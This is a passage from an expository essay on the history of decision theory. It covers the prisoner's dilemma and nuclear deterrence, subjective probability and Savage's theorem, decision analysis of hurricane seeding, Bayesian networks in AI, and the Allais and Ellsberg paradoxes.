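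McKean uses "sub-optimisation" to mean choice from a narrow range of options by anyone below the top of an organisation. It is unavoidable, because no general or chief executive can compare every option at once. But a department can do better by its own measure while making the whole organisation worse off. For example, a sales department that maximises sales per dollar of its own budget might serve only its easiest customers, and the firm would lose the profits it could have made on the rest.

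McKean told a story about a motorcycle policeman who judged his progress by the gap between himself and the car ahead. A motorist he kept catching had his engine modified to reach 120 miles an hour. When the motorist suddenly pulled away one day, the policeman read the gap correctly but wrongly concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off.

Hitch warned that "calculating quantitative solutions using the wrong criteria is equivalent to answering the wrong questions." McKean thought that some partial optimisations might do worse than flipping coins. Neither man wanted to give up the methods. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch called the choice of criteria the central problem of operations research, and McKean told analysts that nobody would give them the right criterion, so they would need "good judgment" to choose one. Decades later, Watts still found no formula for the choice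 and expected it to remain partly subjective.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory the payoffs are the criterion, and in a zero-sum game whatever hurts the enemy helps oneself by the same amount. That fits the attacker and defender above, but it cannot describe a nuclear war that both sides want to avoid. The economist Thomas Schelling, who spent a year at RAND, made this a central complaint of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He thought zero-sum theory had taught strategists a good deal about pure conflict but much less about rivals who also have interests in common. A country that wants to deter an attack has to make its threat known and believed, whereas a player in a zero-sum game never gains by revealing a plan to the opponent.

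Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the best-known non-zero-sum game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, at RAND in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, Zagare (2018) sets it out for two nuclear powers, ranking the outcomes for each from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). State A's rank comes first in each cell.

| | B waits | B attacks |
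|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 (peace) | 1, 4 (B wins) |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 (A wins) | 2, 2 (war) |

A does better by attacking whether B waits (4 rather than 3) or attacks (2 rather than 1). B is in the same position, so both attack and end up at war, although both prefer peace to war. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

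Flood and Dresher had their colleagues Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department, play a game of this type 100 times in a row for small change. In each round a player could cooperate or defect, which correspond to waiting and attacking in the table. The payoffs, in cents, were unequal.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | Alchian ½, Williams 1 | Alchian −1, Williams 2 |
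| **Alchian defects** | Alchian 1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams ½ |

Defecting paid each man more whatever the other did, but Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78, and both cooperated in 60. Alchian finished with 40 cents and Williams with 65. If both had defected throughout, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. Econlib (2013) reprints the economist Barkley Rosser's account, in which Williams, the mathematician, was the first to try cooperating, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end. Alchian had some reason to hold out, since mutual cooperation paid Williams twice as much as it paid him.

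Flood concluded that the players had shown no tendency to settle at the Nash equilibrium. John Nash, whose theory was being tested, objected that 100 rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each can reward or punish the other later. He was right that this makes the experiment a poor test of a single round. But the long game has a known end, and Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* explains that both players should therefore defect in every round. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so both should defect in it. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. Alchian and Williams did not play this way, and they earned more as a result.

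The behaviour of two players is weak evidence about people in general. Lave's *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1960) discusses later experiments that found little cooperation even in repeated play. Lave found more cooperation and attributed the discrepancy to the different techniques of economists and psychologists. Flood and Dresher had hoped that someone would resolve the dilemma with a better theory of such games, but nobody did.

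### The war that never came

Von Neumann believed that nuclear war with the Soviet Union was almost certain and that the United States should attack first. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that von Neumann's reasoning followed from the usual assumptions of game theory. If a first strike has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate, and both sides are rational and selfish, then nuclear confrontation is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Attacking is the better choice for the stronger side, which can crush its rival, and for the weaker side, which must use its weapons before it loses them. Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered a first strike, but neither approved one. Field infers that deterrence worked because the people involved were not entirely rational or selfish in the theory's sense, and that the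 theory offers little guidance about conflict.

Zagare replies that a bridge collapsing because of bad design does not make engineering useless. He doubts that von Neumann saw the Cold War as a prisoner's dilemma, and cites William Poundstone's view that a zero-sum game is more plausible. He also rejects Field's definition of rationality, arguing that the utility axioms allow unselfish goals, so a president horrified by the prospect of killing millions can be as rational as one who is not.

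Zagare adds that the prisoner's dilemma gives no advantage to the side that moves first, so it cannot justify a rush to attack. This is correct, but it answers only part of Field's argument, since the game ends in war whether the players move at the same time or in turn.

His stronger reply changes the game by giving a state that has waited and been attacked a chance to retaliate. It will retaliate, because war (2) ranks above defeat (1) in the table. Attacking a state that waits therefore leads to war rather than victory, and the attacker gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have got by waiting. Neither side can now gain by attacking while the other waits, so peace is an equilibrium between two rational states.

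This shows that rational choice does not by itself lead to war, but the result depends on the victim being able to retaliate. Field's argument starts from the possibility that a first strike would prevent retaliation. Whether it would depended on how many bombers and missiles could survive the attack, and an analyst has to find this out before choosing a game. The political theorist S. M. Amadae gives the prisoner's dilemma a much larger role in American nuclear strategy than Zagare does.

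Schelling had doubted that strategists could settle such matters by deduction. In a passage Field quotes, he argued that the principles of successful play in games of mixed interests have to come partly from observing how people play them. He left open whether rational players could do better than formal theory predicts, but thought that if they could, they should not follow it.

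## Subjective probability and decision analysis

A player in a zero-sum game can work out the safest mix of moves without guessing what the opponent will do. When the outcome depends instead on something that isn't an opponent, such as the weather or a disease, anyone who wants to calculate an expected utility needs a source of probabilities. Most statisticians of the 1940s took a probability to be a frequency. A coin has a one-half probability of heads because heads comes up in about half of a long run of tosses. Nobody can measure such a frequency for a single event, such as next Tuesday's weather or a war between two nuclear powers.

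A few mathematicians and philosophers had revived the older idea of subjective probability, in which a probability is a degree of belief, like the walker's 0.6 for rain. Someone who has read a different forecast can reasonably give a different number. Defenders of this idea had to explain why something as vague as a belief should be a number, and why that number should obey the laws of probability.

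### The Dutch book

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring beliefs by bets, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti did the same a few years later. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 60 cents, her degree of belief in rain is 0.6.

Suppose she also pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not rain. She has spent $1.20, and exactly one of the tickets will pay, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If she had valued each ticket at 40 cents instead, a dealer could have bought both from her for 80 cents, and she would have owed him a dollar. To avoid a sure loss, she must set prices that add up to a dollar. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and she is open to similar ones if her prices violate the other laws of probability. For example,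 when two events cannot both happen, a pair of tickets, one on each event, pays the same as a single ticket on "either", so the prices of the pair must add up to the price of the single ticket.

Conversely, mathematicians showed in the 1950s that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey the laws of probability. But the laws require only that the prices be consistent with each other. Someone in Manchester who always puts the chance of rain at 1 per cent and of no rain at 99 per cent is safe from a Dutch book, even though it rains there far more often than that.

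The argument also needs assumptions about betting. Her prices must measure only her beliefs, which is reasonable for a $1 ticket but not for a $10,000 ticket if she can't afford to lose the money. She must be willing to take bets together that she would take one at a time. And she must be willing to buy and sell at the same price. This last assumption matters most, because it requires her to have an exact degree of belief. A person who knows little about the weather might pay at most 40 cents for either ticket and sell either for no less than 60. If she buys both, she pays at most 80 cents and collects a dollar. If she sells both, she takes in at least $1.20 and pays out a dollar. No dealer can guarantee her a loss, even though she has only a range of degrees of belief in rain. So the Dutch book gives a good reason for exact degrees of belief to behave like probabilities, but a much weaker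 reason to have exact degrees of belief at all.

### Savage's theorem

Savage began as a pure mathematician. He spent 1941–42 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann thought him highly gifted but saw that his real interests lay elsewhere, according to MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive. In 1944 he joined Columbia's wartime Statistical Research Group and turned to statistics. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* connects his later work with the statistician Abraham Wald's idea that a problem in statistics is a decision to make under uncertainty.

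*The Foundations of Statistics* builds everything from states, outcomes and acts, like those in the umbrella table. Savage's states leave nothing relevant open, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles came with their probabilities attached, like lottery tickets with printed odds. Savage supplied no probabilities and started only from a person's preferences among acts. He proved that if those preferences satisfy seven postulates, there is exactly one probability function *P* over the states, together with a utility function *u* over the outcomes, such that for any two acts *f* and *g* with finitely many outcomes,

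*f* ≽ *g* exactly when the sum of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) over all states *s* is at least the sum of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*g*(*s*)).

As before, the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

The first step is to find the walker's probabilities from her choices between bets. She might be offered a choice between $100 if it rains and $100 if a ticket drawn from a drum of 100 is numbered 1 to 59. If she bets on rain, she thinks rain is more than 59 per cent likely. If she switches to the drum when 61 tickets win, her probability is between 0.59 and 0.61, and a drum with more tickets would narrow the range. One of Savage's postulates guarantees that states can be divided finely enough for this, for instance by including the results of many coin tosses in their descriptions. Once the probabilities are known, every act can be treated as a lottery, and her choices among lotteries determine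 the utilities.

Savage's best-known postulate is the sure-thing principle, which underlies his example of the businessman and the election. In its general form, it requires a choice between two acts to depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. For example, a guest is deciding whether to take a coat or an umbrella to an outdoor wedding. If the couple call it off, she will spend the day at home either way, so whether that day would be pleasant or dull shouldn't affect her choice. Savage continued to defend the principle after Maurice Allais got him to violate it.

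Another postulate requires an outcome to be worth the same in every state. Aumann objected to this in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man can choose to win a cash prize either if she survives or if a coin lands heads. Because he loves her and the money would be of little use to him without her, he bets on her survival even if he thinks her chances are somewhat below one half. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thinks her chances are at least one half. Savage's method gives a unique probability only if the wife's survival does not change what the money is worth to the man.

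Many statisticians disliked the approach because two scientists with the same data could reach different conclusions if they began with different beliefs. Savage, de Finetti, the British statistician I. J. Good and a few others spent much of the 1960s answering them. Their best reply was that two people with different initial beliefs will come to agree as evidence accumulates, as long as neither has ruled out the truth from the start. This is much less reassuring when there is little evidence. Lucien Le Cam, in *A Note on Metastatistics*, set out Savage's theorem and then argued that the approach was "too naive for many purposes".

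### Looking before leaping

Savage was careful about where the theory applied. He described it with the proverb "look before you leap", which in its extreme form means foreseeing every state and choosing one plan for a whole life. The opposing proverb is "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by Savage's son, quotes the elder Savage's admission that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic or a game of chess by following the first proverb.

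A person can isolate a small world, a simplified problem whose states, acts and outcomes are all listed in advance, as in the umbrella table. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore calls a world small if it is always feasible to consider the consequences of an act before choosing it, and large if some consequences cannot be considered until they arise. Chess counts as large only because no player can look far enough ahead, since its rules are fixed and every position is in principle foreseeable. A new technology is a worse case because some of its consequences have not occurred to anyone.

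Savage wrote that he could give no exact rules for choosing a small world and that the choice might always be a matter of judgment and experience. The choice matters because the best act may differ between two sensible small worlds drawn from the same situation. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. He complains that modern Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by Bayes' rule, regard the theory as the rational way to choose everywhere. His complaint is fair if the theory is supposed to replace the choice of a small world. It has less force against someone who knowingly builds a small world and asks what it leaves out. The people who turned the theory into a profession described their work in this way.

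### From theorem to profession

Robert Schlaifer, a classicist by training, was teaching statistics at the Harvard Business School when he concluded that the standard methods did not help managers make decisions. He and the mathematician Howard Raiffa rebuilt the subject following Savage's approach, and published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961. Their students learned to draw decision trees, in which a square marks a choice and a circle marks an event outside the chooser's control. The analyst writes values at the tips of the branches and works backwards, averaging at each circle and choosing the best branch at each square.

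The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard named this work in a 1966 paper, "Decision Analysis: Applied Decision Theory", although the foreword to a later collection, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), dates the term to 1963. In the collection, the editors complain that people confuse decision analysis with decision trees, which they compare to confusing surgery with the scalpel. They write that most of the effort and creativity in a real analysis goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results, and relatively little into computing.

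Analysts also had to get probabilities from people who were not used to stating them. One device was a wheel with a coloured sector of adjustable size. An expert would say whether she would rather bet on the event or on the pointer stopping in the sector, and the analyst adjusted the sector until she had no preference. The sector's share of the wheel was then her probability for the event. Except for the wheel, this is how Savage derived probabilities from preferences between bets.

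### The decision to seed hurricanes

In 1962 the US government began Project STORMFURY, which tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into their clouds. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, the theory was that seeding would make clouds outside the eyewall (the ring of storms around the calm centre) grow and compete with it. A new eyewall would form further out, and the winds would slow, as a spinning skater does when extending their arms. Crews seeded Hurricane Debbie on 18 and 20 August 1969, and its strongest winds fell by 31 and 15 per cent respectively.

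A 1970 project notice, reproduced by Weather Modification History, allowed experimenters to seed a storm only if it had at most a 10 per cent chance of coming within 50 miles of a populated area in the next 24 hours. This ruled out the storms most worth weakening. Hurricanes are few and flights expensive, which made it hard to run more experiments before changing the rule. Myron Tribus, an assistant secretary at the Commerce Department, complained that experimenters were flying about half their cloud-seeding missions without seeding, just for comparison. In *Physical View of Cloud Seeding*, he called decision analysis "a more useful tool" than the classical design of experiments because it also takes costs into account.

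An agency in his department commissioned an analysis from the Stanford Research Institute, and Howard, James Matheson and Warner North published it in *Science* in 1972 as "The Decision to Seed Hurricanes". They imagined a storm that was 12 hours from the coast and would do $100 million of property damage if its winds stayed the same. Their decision tree starts with the choice to seed or not, and each branch leads to five possible changes in maximum wind speed.

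| Change in wind | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded | Property damage ($ million) | Added cost of responsibility if seeded ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 0.038 | 0.054 | 335.8 | 167.9 |
| +16% | 0.143 | 0.206 | 191.1 | 57.3 |
| None | 0.392 | 0.480 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| −16% | 0.255 | 0.206 | 46.7 | 0 |
| −34% | 0.172 | 0.054 | 16.3 | 0 |

Leaving the storm alone has an expected cost of

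0.054 × 335.8 + 0.206 × 191.1 + 0.480 × 100 + 0.206 × 46.7 + 0.054 × 16.3 = $116 million.

The same calculation for the seeded storm, plus $250,000 for the seeding, comes to about $94 million. On property damage alone, seeding saves about $22 million, or 19 per cent.

A clerk could check this calculation in a few minutes, but the numbers in the table depend on choices that Howard and his colleagues made. They measured a hurricane by its strongest wind and its harm by property damage. They replaced a continuous range of winds with five cases. They fitted a curve to past storms, on which damage rises with roughly the 4.4th power of wind speed, so a wind 32 per cent faster does more than three times the damage. By comparing average dollar losses, they treated a $300 million disaster as exactly three times as bad as a $100 million one.

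The probabilities for the seeded storm depend on what meteorologists believed about seeding. The study considered three hypotheses, that seeding on average weakens a hurricane, has no effect, or strengthens it. It gave them probabilities of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10 before Debbie, and 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 after. Bayes's rule relates the two sets by multiplying the odds between two hypotheses by how many times likelier the evidence is under one than under the other. Debbie's weakening was about five times as likely if seeding weakens hurricanes as if it has no effect, so the odds between those two hypotheses went from five to one against weakening to even. This is a large change to base on one storm, and it depends on an estimate of how often hurricanes weaken that much by themselves.

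The last column came from a different kind of judgment, about the government's responsibility for a storm it has seeded. If a seeded hurricane gets stronger and hits a town, people will blame the government, and some will sue. Seeding lowers the chance of a stronger storm from 26 per cent to 18, but only an unseeded storm is an act of God. The study set the cost of this responsibility at 50 per cent of the damage if the wind rose by 32 per cent, 30 per cent if it rose by 16 per cent, and 5 per cent if it did not change. This raises the expected cost of seeding by almost $17 million, to about $111 million, which is still $5 million less than the expected cost of not seeding. If the analysts had set the cost of responsibility a third higher, leaving the storm alone would have had the lower expected cost.

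The study also calculated the value of finding out which hypothesis was true before deciding whether to seed. If officials knew that seeding worked, they would seed. If they knew that it did nothing, they would leave the storm alone and avoid an average of $23 million in blame for changes they had not caused. The study valued this knowledge at $13.6 million for a single storm, far more than the cost of another seeding flight. Decision analysts call this the value of information, and it lets them compare the benefit of learning more with the benefit of acting in the same units.

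Klima (2011), in a later study of hurricane modification, reports the conclusion that seeding would be a "complex decision" and would place a "great responsibility" on policy makers. Policy makers never took on that responsibility, and Hurricane Ginger, which crews had seeded in 1971, was the last of the project's four hurricanes. NOAA counts eight days of seeding, and winds weakened on four of them. Weickmann's *Project STORMFURY*, a review from inside NOAA, pointed to features of mature hurricanes that did not fit the theory behind seeding. Meteorologists later found that unseeded hurricanes often form a new outer eyewall and weaken in the same way Debbie had. The project ended in 1983 after what CEDM's *Benefit-cost assessment of potential hurricane modification* calls "decidedly unimpressive results".

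None of this proves the analysis wrong, since it gave a 49 per cent chance that seeding did nothing. But if meteorologists had known how often hurricanes weaken by themselves, Debbie would have been much weaker evidence that seeding works, and no one could have learned that from the arithmetic.

Howard returned to the question of imposed risk in "On Making Life and Death Decisions" (1980), which Howard and Matheson reprint. He imagines a person who is offered $1,000 to take a black pill that kills with probability 1 in 10,000. Someone who finds this just acceptable is valuing small risks at a rate of $10 million per life, although the same person may refuse any sum for certain death. Howard shows how to calculate the price from a person's wealth, expected lifespan and attitude to risk, but he allows only that person, or an agent they have chosen, to use the method. In his view, anyone who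 imposes a large risk on others without their consent is guilty of assault, and a court should stop them unless they are insured for the damages. He took this principle from ethics and built the calculation around it. He also claims that the only rival ethic that could be consistent is one in which a king or a government may do whatever it likes to people. This is hard to believe, since utilitarianism is at least as consistent.

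### Into artificial intelligence

AI researchers in the 1970s mostly did without probability. They were building expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, attached a "certainty factor" to each rule and combined the factors with its own formula. If one rule supported a diagnosis with certainty 0.6 and another with 0.5, the combined certainty was 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. This is sensible if the rules rely on separate evidence, but otherwise it counts the shared evidence twice.

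Probability looked impractical because it seemed to require too many judgments. A full description of 30 yes-or-no facts needs a probability for every combination, or more than a billion probabilities. The alternative was to assume that the facts were independent of each other once the diagnosis was known. Timothy de Dombal's team in Leeds made this assumption in a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. In 1972 they reported that it had diagnosed 91.8 per cent of 304 patients correctly, against 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor on each case. But the assumption is often false, and few people in AI wanted to rely on it.

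Decision analysts had also met this difficulty, because their decision trees grew too large to draw. Howard and Matheson's influence diagrams, which date from 1981, replace the tree with one node for each uncertain quantity, one for each decision and one for the final value. An arrow between two uncertain quantities means that the probability of one may depend on the other, and an arrow into a decision shows what the chooser will know when making it. The diagrams are useful mainly for the arrows they leave out, because each missing arrow represents a judgment that a possible connection can be ignored.

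Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a similar diagram for beliefs alone. He named it a Bayesian network in 1985 and set out the theory in a 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In one of his examples, a burglary or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm, a neighbour may phone about the alarm, and the radio may report the earthquake. A full description of these five events needs 31 probabilities, but the network needs only 10 because it gives each event's probability only for the combinations of its direct causes.

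Suppose, for simplicity, that the alarm sounds whenever there is a burglary or an earthquake and never otherwise. On any given night the probability of a burglary is 1 per cent and that of an earthquake, independently, is 2 per cent. The alarm then sounds on 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98 per cent of nights, and the probability of a burglary given an alarm is 1 / 2.98, or about 34 per cent. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that explains the alarm, and the probability of a burglary drops back to 1 per cent. People reason like this all the time, but it is awkward to write as if-then rules, since a rule from "alarm" to "burglary" needs exceptions for the radio report and for anything else that might set off an alarm.

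The two lines of work met in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a survey by Eric Horvitz, John Breese and Max Henrion. They argued that AI and decision analysis had common roots and similar aims, and that the new diagrams had removed much of the reason for keeping the two fields apart. They wanted expert systems to have utilities as well as probabilities, because the best treatment depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on which disease is most likely. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) notes that "perfect rationality", which AI textbooks define as maximising expected utility with every action, is not a realistic goal in most environments.

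Horvitz also worked with David Heckerman and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani on Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. It used the value of information to suggest what a doctor should look for next under the microscope. Its builders needed an expert to spend about 35 hours working out which features depended on which, and another 40 stating some 14,000 probabilities.

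## The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes

Decision analysts average the values of outcomes, and the case for averaging depends on the independence axiom or on Savage's closely related sure-thing principle. Maurice Allais, a French economist trained as an engineer, and Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, each devised a pair of choices in which many careful people, including Savage, violate these principles.

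### Two choices about millions

Allais stated his problem in francs. In the dollar version that is now usual, a person makes two separate choices.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

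Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. In the first, it seems foolish to risk getting nothing when $1 million is guaranteed. In the second, a 10 per cent chance feels about the same as an 11 per cent chance, and $5 million is much more than $1 million.

No utility function fits both decisions. If *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) are the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, they imply

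*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(0), and so 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0);

0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0), and so 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1).

Subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides gives the first line, subtracting 0.89*u*(0) gives the second, and the two results contradict each other. Caution about money doesn't remove the contradiction. Someone who has little use for the extra $4 million can reasonably take the certain million, but to maximize expected utility she must then also take the 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

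### Savage's tickets

In May 1952, Allais and Savage both attended a conference on risk in Paris. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, notes that the published discussions never mention the paradox. Allais seems to have presented it to Savage in conversation, and Savage made choices that violated his own theory.

Savage admitted this in *The Foundations of Statistics* and explained how he had changed his mind. He imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets that would give the right chances, and he used half the amounts shown here.

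| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier | 0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 0 | $5 million | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Savage takes. If he ignores them, as the sure-thing principle requires, the two choices are identical. He still wanted the certain million, so he switched to the safer option in the second choice. He wrote of the switch, "I have corrected an error".

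The economist Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had chosen a convenient arrangement of tickets. The riskier option in the second choice could pay its $5 million on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. Its chances would be the same, but the two choices would no longer match once the shared columns were removed. Mongin accepts the objection and calls Savage's reasoning specious. That seems too harsh, because a person who cares only about the prizes and their chances has no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. A conclusion she reaches about Savage's tickets should therefore hold for Hagen's too. She can still reject the sure-thing principle, which is what Allais wanted her to do.

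### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's gambles have known probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg took up the economist Frank Knight's distinction between "risk", which numerical probabilities can represent, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. When the paper was published, Ellsberg was working at RAND on the control of nuclear weapons. A decade later he became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

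In Savage's theory, Knight's distinction disappears, because a consistent person's choices reveal an exact probability for every event. Ellsberg tested this with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the player again makes two choices.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: bet on red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
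| First choice: bet on black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Second choice: bet on red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Second choice: bet on black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second, so that they know their chances of winning, which are 30 and 60 in 90. If their choices reflected probabilities, then

*P*(red) > *P*(black), from the first choice;

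*P*(black) + *P*(yellow) > *P*(red) + *P*(yellow), and so *P*(black) > *P*(red), from the second.

Within each choice, a yellow ball pays the same on both bets, so by the sure-thing principle the player should ignore the yellow column. That leaves the same choice between red and black both times.

Ellsberg put such problems to colleagues and gave them time to reconsider. Some obeyed the axioms, but others cheerfully broke them, and he reported that Savage, when last tested, had wanted to keep the choices that violated them. Ellsberg thought such people reasonable and suggested a rule they might be following. They score each bet by averaging its chance of winning on their best estimate with its chance in the worst case they consider possible. The less they trust the estimate, the more weight they give the worst case. With equal weights and a best estimate of 30 black balls, the bet on black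 scores half of 1/3 plus half of 0, or 1/6, against 1/3 for red. The bet on red or yellow scores half of 2/3 plus half of 1/3, or 1/2, against 2/3 for black or yellow. The rule therefore favors red in the first pair and black or yellow in the second, which are the popular choices.

The decision analyst Howard Raiffa replied with an argument about a coin toss. Suppose the player bets on red if the coin lands heads and on black or yellow if it lands tails. She prefers each of these bets to its alternative, so she should prefer this plan to betting on black after heads and on red or yellow after tails. But whatever the colour of the ball, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give her an even chance of $100 and she has no reason to prefer either. This is a strong argument, although it assumes that a preference for each of two bets carries over to a coin toss between them. A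 player who dislikes unknown odds can reject that assumption, because the coin removes the unknown odds from the second plan.

### Norm and description

More evidence that ordinary people violate expected utility would have surprised nobody at the Paris conference and proved little. In Mongin's account, Jacob Marschak defended the theory only as a norm, and Paul Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" as an explanation of how real people behave. Only Milton Friedman made a sustained effort to defend it as a description.

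Allais asked whether a rational person has to obey expected utility theory. He argued that rationality under risk requires only that a person rank gambles consistently, use known probabilities where they exist, and prefer any gamble with a better chance of reaching every level of prize. Expected utility theory requires more, and a list of axioms can't justify the extra requirement, because one can still ask why a rational person should accept each axiom.

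He gave two reasons for making the paradoxical choices. A very prudent person may value certainty, which only the first choice offers. The possible outcomes of a gamble may also complement each other. An 11 per cent chance of $1 million has a different value when the other 89 per cent also pays $1 million, because together they guarantee the money. This contradicts the usual defence of independence, that outcomes which cannot both occur cannot affect each other's value.

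The French engineer Georges Morlat gave the conference another example, with two choices between gambles. In the first choice, one gamble carries a 1 per cent risk of the guillotine and the other a 2 per cent risk. In the second, the risks are 49 and 50 per cent. Both times, the safer gamble offers an even chance of 2,000 francs and the riskier one an even chance of a million. Morlat reported that many reasonable people refuse the extra risk in the first choice but accept it in the second, because 49 and 50 per cent seem nearly the same. Expected utility theory requires them to accept it both times or refuse it both times.

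Mongin distinguishes two conclusions that Allais might have drawn. The weaker is that a rational person may depart from expected utility, and the stronger is that in some circumstances she must. He judges that Allais's reasons for particular choices support only the weaker one. He also finds in Allais the idea that rationality belongs to a person who can bring her choices under general rules and answer for them. If such a person sincerely adopted a rule that only the paradoxical choices satisfied, expected utility would be wrong for her.

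This would require a way to identify rational people. Allais sent a long questionnaire to decision theorists and other selected correspondents, and gave a shorter version to his seminar in Paris. He analysed 101 sets of answers, and reported decades later that 46 per cent violated expected utility theory on the paradox questions. Allais's critics pointed out that a respondent's reputation or education is a poor test of rationality.

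From the late 1970s, most decision theorists treated the paradox as a fact about behaviour. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a version with smaller prizes, in Israeli currency. Of their 72 subjects, 82 per cent preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400, and 61 per cent made both choices. Mongin thinks the rate of violation was unusually high because the amounts were well chosen. In most of the other studies he reviews, the rate was between 27 and 42 per cent.

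Kahneman and Tversky used such results to support prospect theory, a descriptive account in which people give certain outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. They left it to defenders of expected utility to say how people ought to choose. Economists could then use the axioms to give advice and psychology to predict what people would do without advice. *A Tale of Two Rationalities* (Foka-Kavalieraki, 2025) reports that *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* counts Kahneman and Tversky as part of the same Cold War tradition. That is plausible, because an experimenter who calls a choice a bias is still measuring people against the axioms.

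The division of labour protected the axioms from contrary evidence. Choices that agreed with the axioms counted as evidence that the theory described people well, while choices that violated them were treated as mistakes. But Savage had recommended his axioms in Paris as principles that nobody would deliberately violate, and an experiment can test that claim.

### Asking people about the axioms

Tversky had tried to check it himself in 1974, when he and Paul Slovic gave 29 students Allais's problem. Students who had made the paradoxical choices then read a case for Savage, and those who had obeyed the axiom read a case for Allais. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 made the paradoxical choices. The researchers then had other students rate both arguments before choosing. The ratings tended to favour Allais, but the choices clearly favoured expected utility, and Mongin says Slovic and Tversky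 did not know how to explain this.

Other experimenters got different results. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon reported that business executives moved towards the axiom when he interviewed them about their choices, though he may have persuaded them without meaning to. In 1979 he and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to rate general rules from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their choices. In problems like Allais's, ten people made choices that fitted expected utility perfectly, but on average even they rated its rules lower than a rule of preferring certainty.

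In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people to commit to a rule before seeing what it implied. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision might determine their pay. Eighty-three per cent accepted the independence rule, while only 14 per cent accepted a reversed version that the experimenters had added as a check.

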